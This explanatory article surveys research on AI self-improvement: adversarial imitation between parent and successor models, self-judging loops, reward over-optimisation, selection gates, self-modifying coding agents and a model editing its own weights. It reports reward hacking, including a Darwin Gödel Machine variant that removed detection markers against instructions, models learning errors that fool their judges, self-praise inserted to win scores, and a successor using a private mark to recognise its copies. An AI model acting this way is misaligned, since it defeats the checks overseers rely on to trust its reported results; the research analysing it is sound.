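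Their largest student even scored slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat, 52.1 to 51.7, on one set of chat questions that GPT-4o graded. But before training, when the student was still an ordinary open model, it had already scored 50.0, less than two points below GPT-5-Chat. On a scale where the two models started so close, a lead of 0.4 points is poor evidence that the student had overtaken GPT-5-Chat. Ye and colleagues had also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint to report.

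*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied joint training to reasoning, with one model as both imitator and judge. The imitator answered questions that had expert answers. The judge saw an expert answer next to one of the imitator's and had to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 44.2% to 57.5%. The same model scored 66.2% when it was trained with a program that checked its answers.

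The judge can declare a tie because, once the imitator is as good as the expert, a judge that has to choose can only guess, and the reward becomes noise. In a smaller model, removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and showing the judge one answer at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

The order of two answers can also bias a comparison between them. When DeepSeek had to pick its own answer from a pair without any training for the task, it gave the student's answer 54 to 69 percentage points more probability, depending on the subject, when that answer came first than when it came second. A reward based on one such comparison would mostly have measured the order of the answers.

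Scores from a judge that keeps changing are also hard to compare over time. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the reward depends on which student answers the judge has learned from. A student's score can therefore rise or fall because the judge has changed, so a parent can't use these scores to decide whether a later successor is better than an earlier one. Continuing to train the judge on old student answers makes the reward more stable. Cai and colleagues also did this, and their smaller model's accuracy dropped to 35.4% without it.

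In these experiments, the student learned to approach the standard of answers from experts or a stronger model. A closed loop has no such answers, so if a parent and its successor have only each other to imitate, any improvement in the successor has to come from their competition.

### The private-mark argument

For a successor to overtake its parent, the competition would have to reward more than imitation. The definition of "strictly more intelligent" suggests training the successor to spot when its parent is imitating it, while making sure that it can still pass as its parent. The successor might then learn to set problems that it can solve and its parent can't.

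But a private mark, such as the secret word in the earlier example, is enough to meet the definition. The claims below about how this loophole would affect training rest on argument, because no experiment discussed here has trained a successor in this way.

Suppose the successor solves 80% of a certain kind of problem and its parent solves 60%. The successor, acting as judge, sets one problem and accepts its partner if the answer is right. It then accepts 80% of its own copies and 60% of its parent's imitations, which gives a distinguishing advantage of ½ × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.1. Setting 20 problems and accepting a partner that solves at least 15 raises the advantage to about 0.34. Suppose instead that copies of the successor always answer a certain harmless question with the same unusual word, which the parent doesn't know. By asking that one question, the judge can accept every copy and reject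 every imitation, which gives an advantage of 0.5, the highest possible.

Training that rewards a higher advantage would therefore favour the mark over the real difference in ability. Once the successor had learned the mark, it could gain nothing more by learning to set or solve harder problems. This could happen without anyone planning it, because if copies of the successor happened to share a habit that helped them recognise each other, training would reinforce it.

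Research on robots shows that judges do pick up irrelevant marks. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated robot arms to imitate human demonstrations, with a judge that tried to tell the robot's camera images from the demonstrations. At first the judge could rely on relevant differences, such as whether the arm had lifted a block. As the robot improved, these differences shrank and the judge had to rely more on irrelevant ones. When the gripper in the demonstrations had a different colour from the robot's own, the robot learned the task less well, because it couldn't change its colour to satisfy the judge. A language model that could create its own marks would give a judge even more irrelevant differences to rely on.

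The case for joint training is that the parent could keep learning too. It would soon learn to recognise a simple password or a favourite phrase from past games, and the successor would need something harder to copy. If this continued, the differences that lasted might be real abilities, because those take longer to learn. Adversarial training has worked very well for generating images, where the judge compares the results with real pictures. Between two language models, though, the successor might invent new marks as quickly as its parent learned the old ones, and the two could compete indefinitely without either becoming more capable.

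One remedy is to make marks useless to the judge. Żołna and colleagues took images from the start of each attempt, before the robot or the human had done anything relevant, and trained the judge not to tell them apart. This stopped it from relying on the colour of the gripper. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar for written reasoning. Its good examples include the model's own reasoning when it reaches the expert's answer, and its bad examples include expert reasoning with deliberate errors, so style alone no longer separates the two. But someone has to know in advance which differences are irrelevant or which answers to trust, and a closed loop was supposed to work without that knowledge.

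*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* proposes a smaller next step, in which the judge chooses each question from a set whose answers a program can check. A successor could still hide a mark in the wording of its answers, but the program would show whether the successor had become better at catching its parent without solving more problems.

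## Letting a model judge its own answers

In the imitation experiments, DeepSeek was stronger than the student, so its verdicts gave the student information it lacked. The most capable model of its time has no stronger model to learn from. If it judges its own answers and trains on the ones it prefers, it receives no new facts, and it isn't obvious what it could learn.

A model could learn to use what it already knows more reliably by judging its own answers. When it answers the same question several times, it often produces both good and bad answers. If it can tell them apart, training on the good ones makes it produce good answers more often. Checking adds information because it uses knowledge and computing time that a single attempt does not.

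### Recognising an answer and producing one

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 40% of the time. If it writes four independent answers, all four are wrong 13% of the time (0.6 to the fourth power), so at least one is right 87% of the time. How much this helps the model depends on the judge. In the table, the judge accepts or rejects each answer, then picks at random from the accepted answers, or from all four if it accepted none.

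| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 87% |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 61% |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Misled | 30% | 80% | 21% |

The middling judge accepts half of all answers, and 64% of those are right. About 6% of the time it rejects all four answers, which lowers the final accuracy to 61%. The coin-flipping judge doesn't help, however many answers the model writes, and the misled judge makes the model worse.

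*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers a judge keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. For the middling judge, the gap is 64 − 40, or 24 points. A model can improve using its own judgment only where this gap is positive, so it must recognise good answers better than it produces them.

A positive gap also requires some variation in the model's answers to the same question. A model could average 40% by getting the same 40% of questions right every time and failing the rest. Picking from four attempts would then be no better than taking one, even with a perfect judge. Finally, training has to reproduce the quality of the selected answers, which Song and colleagues say it usually does quite well.

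### Early results

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write answers and grade them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one and trained the model to favour the former. They did this twice, with about 4,000 pairs in the first round and 7,000 in the second.

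To measure progress, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of the comparisons before it trained on its own grades, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grading also improved, which raised the hope that better grading would keep improving its answers. But the model didn't improve in mathematics or logical reasoning. They concluded that the training mainly helped it use its existing knowledge, and they expected the effect to level off.

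Song and colleagues measured the gap directly in several families of models. On school mathematics, the smallest models solved some of the problems but had almost no gap, or a negative one. After adjusting for how much room each model had to improve, they found that the gap grew with the computing used in pre-training for some judging methods.

The type of task mattered too. On trivia questions, a model with 72 billion weights was right 41% of the time, but judging its own answers added less than one point. A model that never learned a fact usually can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, and judging added 17 points. Versions with 7 billion weights or fewer gained practically nothing on sudoku, so a model can be unable to check its answers even when checking only requires looking for repeated numbers.

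Song and colleagues also paired different writers and judges. A more capable judge widened the gap for the same writer, while a more capable writer narrowed it for the same judge, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A parent judging better and better successors would presumably have the same difficulty.

### How long the gains last

If the middling judge's mistakes were independent each time, the process could continue. A successor that matched the selected answers would start at 61%, the next would reach 79%, and the one after that 91%. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so each round removes only the errors it can detect.

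Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it didn't last longer in larger models. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to get at least one answer right in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. This may be because the judge rejected rare correct answers, so training made them even rarer.

Later experiments mostly found similar limits. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a model's average over four benchmarks levelled off after the third of six rounds. *EvoCoT* (2025) reports that most of its models stopped improving after one or two rounds. One model's score rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9. EvoCoT gave the models the correct answers and had them write the reasoning, so poor judging can't be the only cause of a plateau.

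Some methods replace the judge with a vote. The model answers a question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. Suppose 40% of the attempts are right. If the wrong attempts are scattered over many different answers, the right answer wins the vote, and training makes the model more likely to give it. But if 45% of the attempts share one wrong answer, training makes the model more likely to give that answer instead.

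*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested a range of rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. With all of them, accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. With voting, the initial rise was as fast as in training on true answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that, after such training, correctly calculated that a chemistry problem called for 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for a problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts at each problem gave the same answer, so they all earned the full reward.

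Such a shortcut can spread because training on one problem also changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) identifies this effect as one cause of the collapse. Theories that consider one problem at a time omit this effect.

Harder questions also make the vote less reliable. In *AERO* (2026), a model moved on to harder questions as it improved, and by the fifth round the majority answer was right only 35% of the time. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit with logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion weights could improve on its own at puzzles with two or three people, but it couldn't progress to six or eight without being given the true answers.

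*RemoteZero* (2026) is a partial exception. Its model, which reasons about geographical images, improved through all six rounds, though more slowly towards the end. It kept improving when the number of training questions was repeatedly doubled, so some plateaus may come from running out of questions rather than from the judge. But the new questions came from an existing dataset, so the model still relied on outside material, even without answers.

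### Mistakes that convince the judge

A judge that misses some errors limits how much a model can improve. Training can also teach the model to make those errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on school mathematics. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made it favour answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected. A separate program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but training did not use the results.

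The judge accepted 72% of the model's answers on the held-out test before training and 94% after it. The model's true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In one of the three runs, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after it, while accepting about 96% of right answers both times. In the example with four answers, the judge would have raised accuracy from 40% to about 50% before this training, but only to about 42% after it.

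Zhou also ran a version that rewarded correct answers and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the judge's verdicts became no more favorable than the results justified. So the judge's verdicts caused the problem, not the training method.

Llama and Gemma models, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers than before, so the problem was not just a model's preference for its own writing. A panel of judges helps only if some catch mistakes that the others miss. A rule that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. When Zhou used this rule as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once.

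The size of the effect depends heavily on the experiment's design. Zhou required short answers without written-out reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the difference must be small when the model is usually right. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a related test, and the difference after training was only 9 points. In a repetition with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. But improving a model beyond its current abilities means working on problems it often gets wrong, where the risk is greatest.

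To remedy this, Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recalculate and to reject when uncertain. The judge could evidently solve most of the problems, but plausible answers misled it.

Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. If it solves 93% of the problems, as Zhou's did when working alone, it can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), whose author is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, is named for the same limit. On code, committing first helped the larger judges but hurt a small one whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

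The self-improvement loop was supposed to exploit a model's ability to recognise solutions that it couldn't have found. A judge that has to solve each problem first loses that advantage. Zhou's judge was useful because it solved far more problems than the writer, which had to answer without reasoning. Training on the judge's verdicts barely changed accuracy, though even training on the true answers added only three points in such a short run.

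### Too much training on a learned reward

Companies have long faced a version of this problem with reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score the reward model gives but makes the answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured this effect. Human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model to score highly on one of these imperfect copies.

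The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed this formula:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's output probabilities from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. For example, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the true gain is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, and falls back to zero at d = 7.4.

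Removing the separate reward model doesn't help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, the kind of training Yuan and Zhou used.

More preference data does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the largest true gain available from M comparisons and a divergence of K. Apart from constants, it is:

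gain ≈ √(min(log M, K))

Further optimisation improves the answers until K reaches log M, after which only more comparisons can improve them. Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000 in their experiments, but √(log M) grows by a factor of only 1.4 over that range. The rule fitted the best gold scores closely, although log M without the square root often fitted nearly as well. They chose among existing answers or reweighted them, without training the language model, and a gold model again stood in for people.

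A model that judges itself collects no new comparisons from people. If the rule applies here, M stays fixed while every round of training increases K. The model would then use up the information in its judge and start to exploit the judge's errors.

A small amount of outside information can help a lot when a model judges its own answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on its own evaluations collapsed while its reward was still rising. Supplying true answers for 1% of the training prompts prevented the collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that was learning to predict what a computer environment would show next. It also learned to insert praise for its own predictions, because the judge gave higher scores to predictions that included praise. Its developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't affect.

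### Judges that run the answer

Confident writing doesn't affect a program that runs code or checks a proof. *Absolute Zero* (2025) used such a judge to let a model set its own exercises. The model might write a program that sorts a list and drops the first item, and supply the input 3, 1, 2. The computer runs the program and gets 2, 3. This gives the model several exercises with known results: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs.

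Here the extra information comes from running the program, which produces the answer to the model's own exercise, so the model doesn't need to supply it. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, the extra information came from the rules of Go, which determined who won each game.

In Zhou's experiment with code, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then read them and chose the ones it rated best. Of the chosen programs, 29% passed the hidden tests, compared with 27% of programs picked at random. Running the tests on all 16 would have found a passing program whenever there was one.

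*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a model with 4 billion weights set its own exercises and a program judged its answers. The model roughly doubled its accuracy on a fresh exam. Earlier versions of the experiment had also seemed to succeed over three generations, but they had measured progress with the loop's own questions. Most of that gain disappeared when the model was asked for answers in neutral wording, because it had mainly adapted to the way the loop tested it. So even a loop with a reliable judge needs a held-out test.

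Errors can also build up in the model that sets the exercises. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) used formal verification in exercises about whether programs behave identically. In each of seven rounds, it retrained the exercise-setting model from the original base model on all the material it had kept. The weights therefore did not carry biases from one round to the next, but progress had to come from the growing collection of exercises.

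### What checkable tasks leave out

Skill at checkable tasks doesn't always transfer. In *SWE-growth* (2026), one model planted faults in software and another learned to repair them, with guidance from a third model that stayed fixed. Increasing the number of source tasks from 101 to 1,000 raised the score on a test of software repair from 32.0% to 33.3%, but the score on a test of command-line work fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. Both changes are small, and they give no evidence that more practice at repairs made the model more capable in general.

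A checker also covers only what somebody has specified. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests don't include. Training that rewards passing the check rewards such a program as much as a correct one.

Choosing exercises is harder to automate. A computer can confirm that an exercise has an answer, but not that practising it will teach the model anything useful. People can guide the choice by writing templates, but *EVE* (2026) points out that the templates' designer then determines the kinds of questions and their difficulty.

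Programs can't check many other kinds of work, such as deciding which research question to pursue or whether an explanation is sound. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a list of criteria before it reads an answer, but leaves this to future work. Fixed criteria would make the judge harder to sway, but someone would still have to decide whether the criteria were right.

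## Choosing which successor to keep

AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, chose between versions of itself by having them play each other. From time to time, the newest version of its neural network played 400 games against the best version so far. If the new version won more than 55% of them, it replaced the old one and played the games that later versions learned from.

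Many systems that build successors today make variants, score them and keep the best. They can err by keeping a variant that isn't better or by rejecting one that is.

### How often a gate makes mistakes

For two equally strong networks, the share of wins over 400 games has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The 55% threshold is therefore two standard errors above an even result, and an equally strong network passes it about 2% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for networks of different strengths, assuming the games are independent.

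| True win rate against the old version | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 11% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate almost never passes a weaker network, but it also rejects about nine in ten networks that are slightly stronger. Each test would need 2,500 games to put a 52% win rate two standard errors above 50%. Rejecting slightly stronger networks probably did little harm, because training continued after a failed test and small gains could add up until a later version passed. A parent that discards each rejected successor and starts again would lose those gains.

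AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced later the same year, had no gate. It continually updated a single network and always used the latest version to play new games, but it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero. It may not have needed a gate because each update was small and the rules of the game supplied a reliable reward. If an update led the network to choose bad moves, those moves would lose games, and training would make them rarer. A parent doesn't have this protection if its successors can exploit the reward.

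### The best of many variants

The 2% error rate applies to a single candidate. If 50 equal candidates take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Picking the highest scorer from a group can make a successor seem better than its parent when it isn't. Suppose a parent makes 20 variants, each with a true success rate of 50%, and scores each on 200 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will average about 56.6%. If the parent's true success rate is also 50%, it will seem to have produced a successor 6.6 points better than itself.

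Selection still works when the variants really differ, but it exaggerates the gain. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about as much as luck adds to their scores, the top scorer of 20 will typically score 9.3 points above average but have a true rate only about 4.6 points above average. In the next round, a parent with a recorded score of 56.6% but a true rate of 50% could therefore reject a successor with a true rate of 54%.

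The most direct remedy is to test the winner and its parent again on fresh tasks. In the example with 20 equal variants, the winner's expected score then falls back to 50%. Once someone uses those tasks to choose a successor, however, they are no longer fresh. *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a system that improves the software around a fixed model, therefore divides its tasks into training, validation and test sets, and uses the test set only to measure the final agent.

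Repeated runs also reduce noise. If chance alone determines whether each attempt succeeds, five runs on the same 200 tasks reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, and the best of 20 equally capable variants then scores about 53%.

A parent can also require a margin, as long as it sets the margin before seeing the scores. Otherwise it can always choose one that its favourite clears. In the example, a lead of about 6 points keeps the risk of a false success near 5% when the parent tests one variant, but it needs a lead of about 10 points when it picks the best of 20.

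### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of selection to a coding agent that modifies itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

The agent consisted of a language model and the code around it, including its instructions and tools. Successors differed only in their code. They all used the same frozen model, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment.

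In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent agent. The parent read the records of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code. The new agent then took a coding test. One successful line of agents added the ability to edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of agents that evolve in this way, distinguishes between selecting a parent and admitting a new candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine admitted any agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, and kept all admitted agents in an archive. It selected for improvement when choosing parents, by favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Two ancestors of the final agent had scored below their own parents, so requiring each new agent to score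 at least as well as its parent would have ended that lineage.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the search used, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Selection error probably explains much of the difference, since a score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of almost 7 points. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the agent must have scored below 30.7% on the others.

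Two controls tested which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in later agents did not affect the quality of the changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other control had no archive and built each change on the latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both controls on both benchmarks.

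The improvements also carried over to benchmarks not used in the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, going from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the original agent solved 19.0%, so the search had evidently found better ways to use a model that weren't specific to the original one.

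Zhang and colleagues also saw reward hacking in a separate experiment, where they asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. A program detected such claims using special markers in the agents' records. One variant removed the markers, despite instructions not to, and so scored highly without solving the problem. Someone had to read the code to find this, because the variant had disabled the detector and testing it on new tasks would not have exposed the problem.

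### The best scorer and the best ancestor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving its own code, because improving its code is itself a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the link is weak. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's score in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the best score among its descendants was only 0.285. For SICA, a similar system, it was 0.444.

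An agent with a modest score can be worth keeping if its changes help later agents find improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes such changes, including code that tracks performance and code that passes knowledge to later generations.

Wang and colleagues therefore rate each agent by its whole family. They add up the tasks solved by the agent and all its descendants, then divide by the number of tasks they attempted. Here is an example with invented results:

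| | Own result | One child | Other child | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 78 of 150 (52%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 90 of 150 (60%) |

A rule based on each agent's own score would select A as the starting point for the next variant, while the family rule would select B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses partly at random, so that agents with few results so far also get a chance.

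This rating had a correlation of 0.778 with the later success of an agent's descendants, after Wang and colleagues removed the results that overlapped most directly with what they were predicting. But that figure gives more weight to agents with more test results. With equal weights, the correlation falls to 0.512, compared with 0.406 for the Darwin machine and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, the family rating had a clearly higher correlation than the other two with either weighting.

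Some of the family total's advantage may come from having more data. A score on a few dozen tasks depends a lot on luck, so it predicts anything poorly, including the success of descendants. The family total averages out some of that luck because children share most of their parent's code. The weak correlations therefore don't prove that coding and self-improvement are very different skills.

The three methods began with the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 tasks. The Huxley machine's best agent solved 34, the Darwin machine's solved 32, and SICA's solved 30, though SICA broke down partway through. A lead of two tasks means little, but the Huxley machine also used less than half the Darwin machine's computing time.

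A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the winner on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that were not among those 500. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, a gain about two-thirds as large as the first. A human-designed agent with the same underlying model solved one fewer task than the winner.

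Rating agents by their descendants is affordable here because each descendant requires only a change to some code, not a new training run.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model change itself instead of the software around it. The model was Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. In each session, it received its graded answers to 256 practice math problems. It could read its weights and internal activity, and write code to change some of the weights. It could not use ordinary training, but it could compare edited and unedited copies of itself on practice problems.

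In the main series of eight sessions, Fan and colleagues also withheld some practice problems from the model. Before the model submitted an edit, a program compared the edited and original versions on 256 of these problems. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. The final test of submitted edits used 490 other problems, with eight answers to each. The original model scored 57.2% on that test.

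| Session | Gain in the check, in points | Decision | Accuracy on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | 6.6 | Submitted | 61.3% |
| 5 | 0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 6 | 0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 8 | 2.5 | Submitted | 63.8% |

Sessions 3, 4 and 7 are missing from the table because the model ended them without keeping an edit. In total, it submitted three edits and withdrew in five sessions.

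Luck is a poor explanation for the best gain, 6.6 points, even though it produced a gain of the same size among the 20 equal variants. The best gain here has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and picking the best of three equally good edits would inflate it by only about 0.7 points on average.

Much of the gain seems to come from finishing more answers within the limit of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). The original model often ran out of tokens, sometimes because it repeated one sentence hundreds of times. The edit from session 8 reduced the share of unfinished answers from 33.6% to 26.1%. This helps a user with the same limit, but it doesn't show that the model can now solve problems that were too hard for it before.

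Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so the edit from session 8 replaced the one from session 2 instead of adding to its gains. The rise also depended on the order of the sessions, because each newly submitted edit replaced the last one without being compared with it. If session 1 had come after session 2, accuracy would have dropped from 61.3% to 57.8%.

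A gate that kept the edit with the best result in the check would have kept the edit from session 2 and rejected the better edit from session 8. One possible reason is that the check favoured edits that suit short answers, since it allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the limit in the final test. The final test did not include the withdrawn edits, so nobody knows whether the model discarded a good one.

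In other sessions in the study, a smaller model, with 9 billion weights, tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the test couldn't reveal whether an edit made it fail problems it had been getting right. The model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

The 27-billion-weight model also repaired a copy of itself in which Fan and colleagues had overwritten part of one layer with random numbers. The repair raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It changed 20 blocks of weights, but only one was damaged, and changing that one alone would have raised accuracy to 55%. The model accepted all 20 changes together because they were better than no change. Testing them separately would have produced a much better repair.

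The study is a preprint on one family of models, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication as of 26 November.

### When the internal score stops being useful

A gate takes much more computation when every candidate needs a training run. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which coding agents post-trained a separate model, NVIDIA's 30-billion-weight Nemotron, for a public logic-puzzle contest. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried different changes to the training recipe. An eighth ran the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, which gave the system a basis for setting its margin.

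Every run started from the same base model, so no trained weights carried over between rounds. Instead, the system passed on a written plan for the next experiments. Its final model scored 0.86 on the contest's public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth among about 4,000.

In later rounds, some variants reached record scores of 0.93 to 0.94 on the system's internal test. Their scores on equation puzzles, long stuck at about 0.65, rose as high as 0.82. But their leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. These variants would have looked like a breakthrough if the gate had used only the internal test. The agent in charge of the plan began looking for changes that raised the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

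Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as evidence that the system could make discoveries and not just optimise a score. That claim seems too strong, because people had already written part of the answer into the system's fixed instructions. The instructions prioritised the leaderboard over the internal test and required the agent to pay attention to any gap between them. The agent still had to notice the gap and work out what to try next.

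Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* calls the resulting improvement modest. It quotes Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, who points out that programs have refined themselves through feedback for decades. He thinks it is much harder to do the research that a more powerful successor would require.

The system read the leaderboard after every round and used it to plan the next one, so the leaderboard wasn't a clean held-out test either. The final 0.86 may include some luck from selection. The human entries' scores may too, since their makers could also see the leaderboard and adjust their models to it.

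## Giving an AI the job of training another model

Amazon's agents post-trained a model for a single puzzle contest. A company that releases an assistant has to make it useful for whatever people ask, and no single score measures that. In autumn 2026, Huang and colleagues gave AI agents this broader job in RSI Arena.

### Ten agents and one base model

Ten agents, each run by a different company's language model, started from the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion weights. Each agent had up to six days, $300 for its own model calls and 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that train AI models). The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which checkpoint to submit. Their instructions gave no target benchmark, only a notice that hidden tests and human evaluators would judge the result.

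Huang and colleagues then ran the ten models on 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. They also had visitors to a website ask questions and vote between two anonymous answers. They compared the ten models with NVIDIA's own assistant, which NVIDIA had post-trained from the same base model.

All ten agents produced a working assistant. The base model had never learned the marker that ends an answer, so every agent had to teach its model to stop. People still ran the platform, and at one point they stepped in because the agents' jobs were reserving so much memory that processors sat idle.

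### How close the models came to NVIDIA's

To put the benchmarks on one scale, Huang and colleagues calculated how much of the distance from the base model to NVIDIA's assistant each model had covered:

progress = 100 × (model − base) / (NVIDIA − base)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA's assistant 66.0 and the model that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained 46.0. The Astra-trained model's progress was therefore 100 × 31.4/51.4, or 61%. Huang and colleagues used the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA's assistant led the base model by more than 10 points, because dividing by a small gap would make the ratio meaningless. The table gives five of the 12 results for the Astra-trained model.

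| Benchmark | Base model | NVIDIA's assistant | Astra-trained model | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 3.0 | 48.1 | 9.1 | 14% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 14.6 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 61% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 15.0 | 33.3 | 27.7 | 69% |
| MRCR (finding details in long texts) | 4.4 | 19.3 | 16.6 | 82% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.2 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 116% |

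Across 12 results, the Astra-trained model closed a median of 76% of the gap, the midpoint between its results on IFBench and MRCR. The medians for the other nine models were between 32% and 57%. The Astra-trained model's individual results ranged from near-total failure at competition mathematics to a small lead over NVIDIA in general knowledge.

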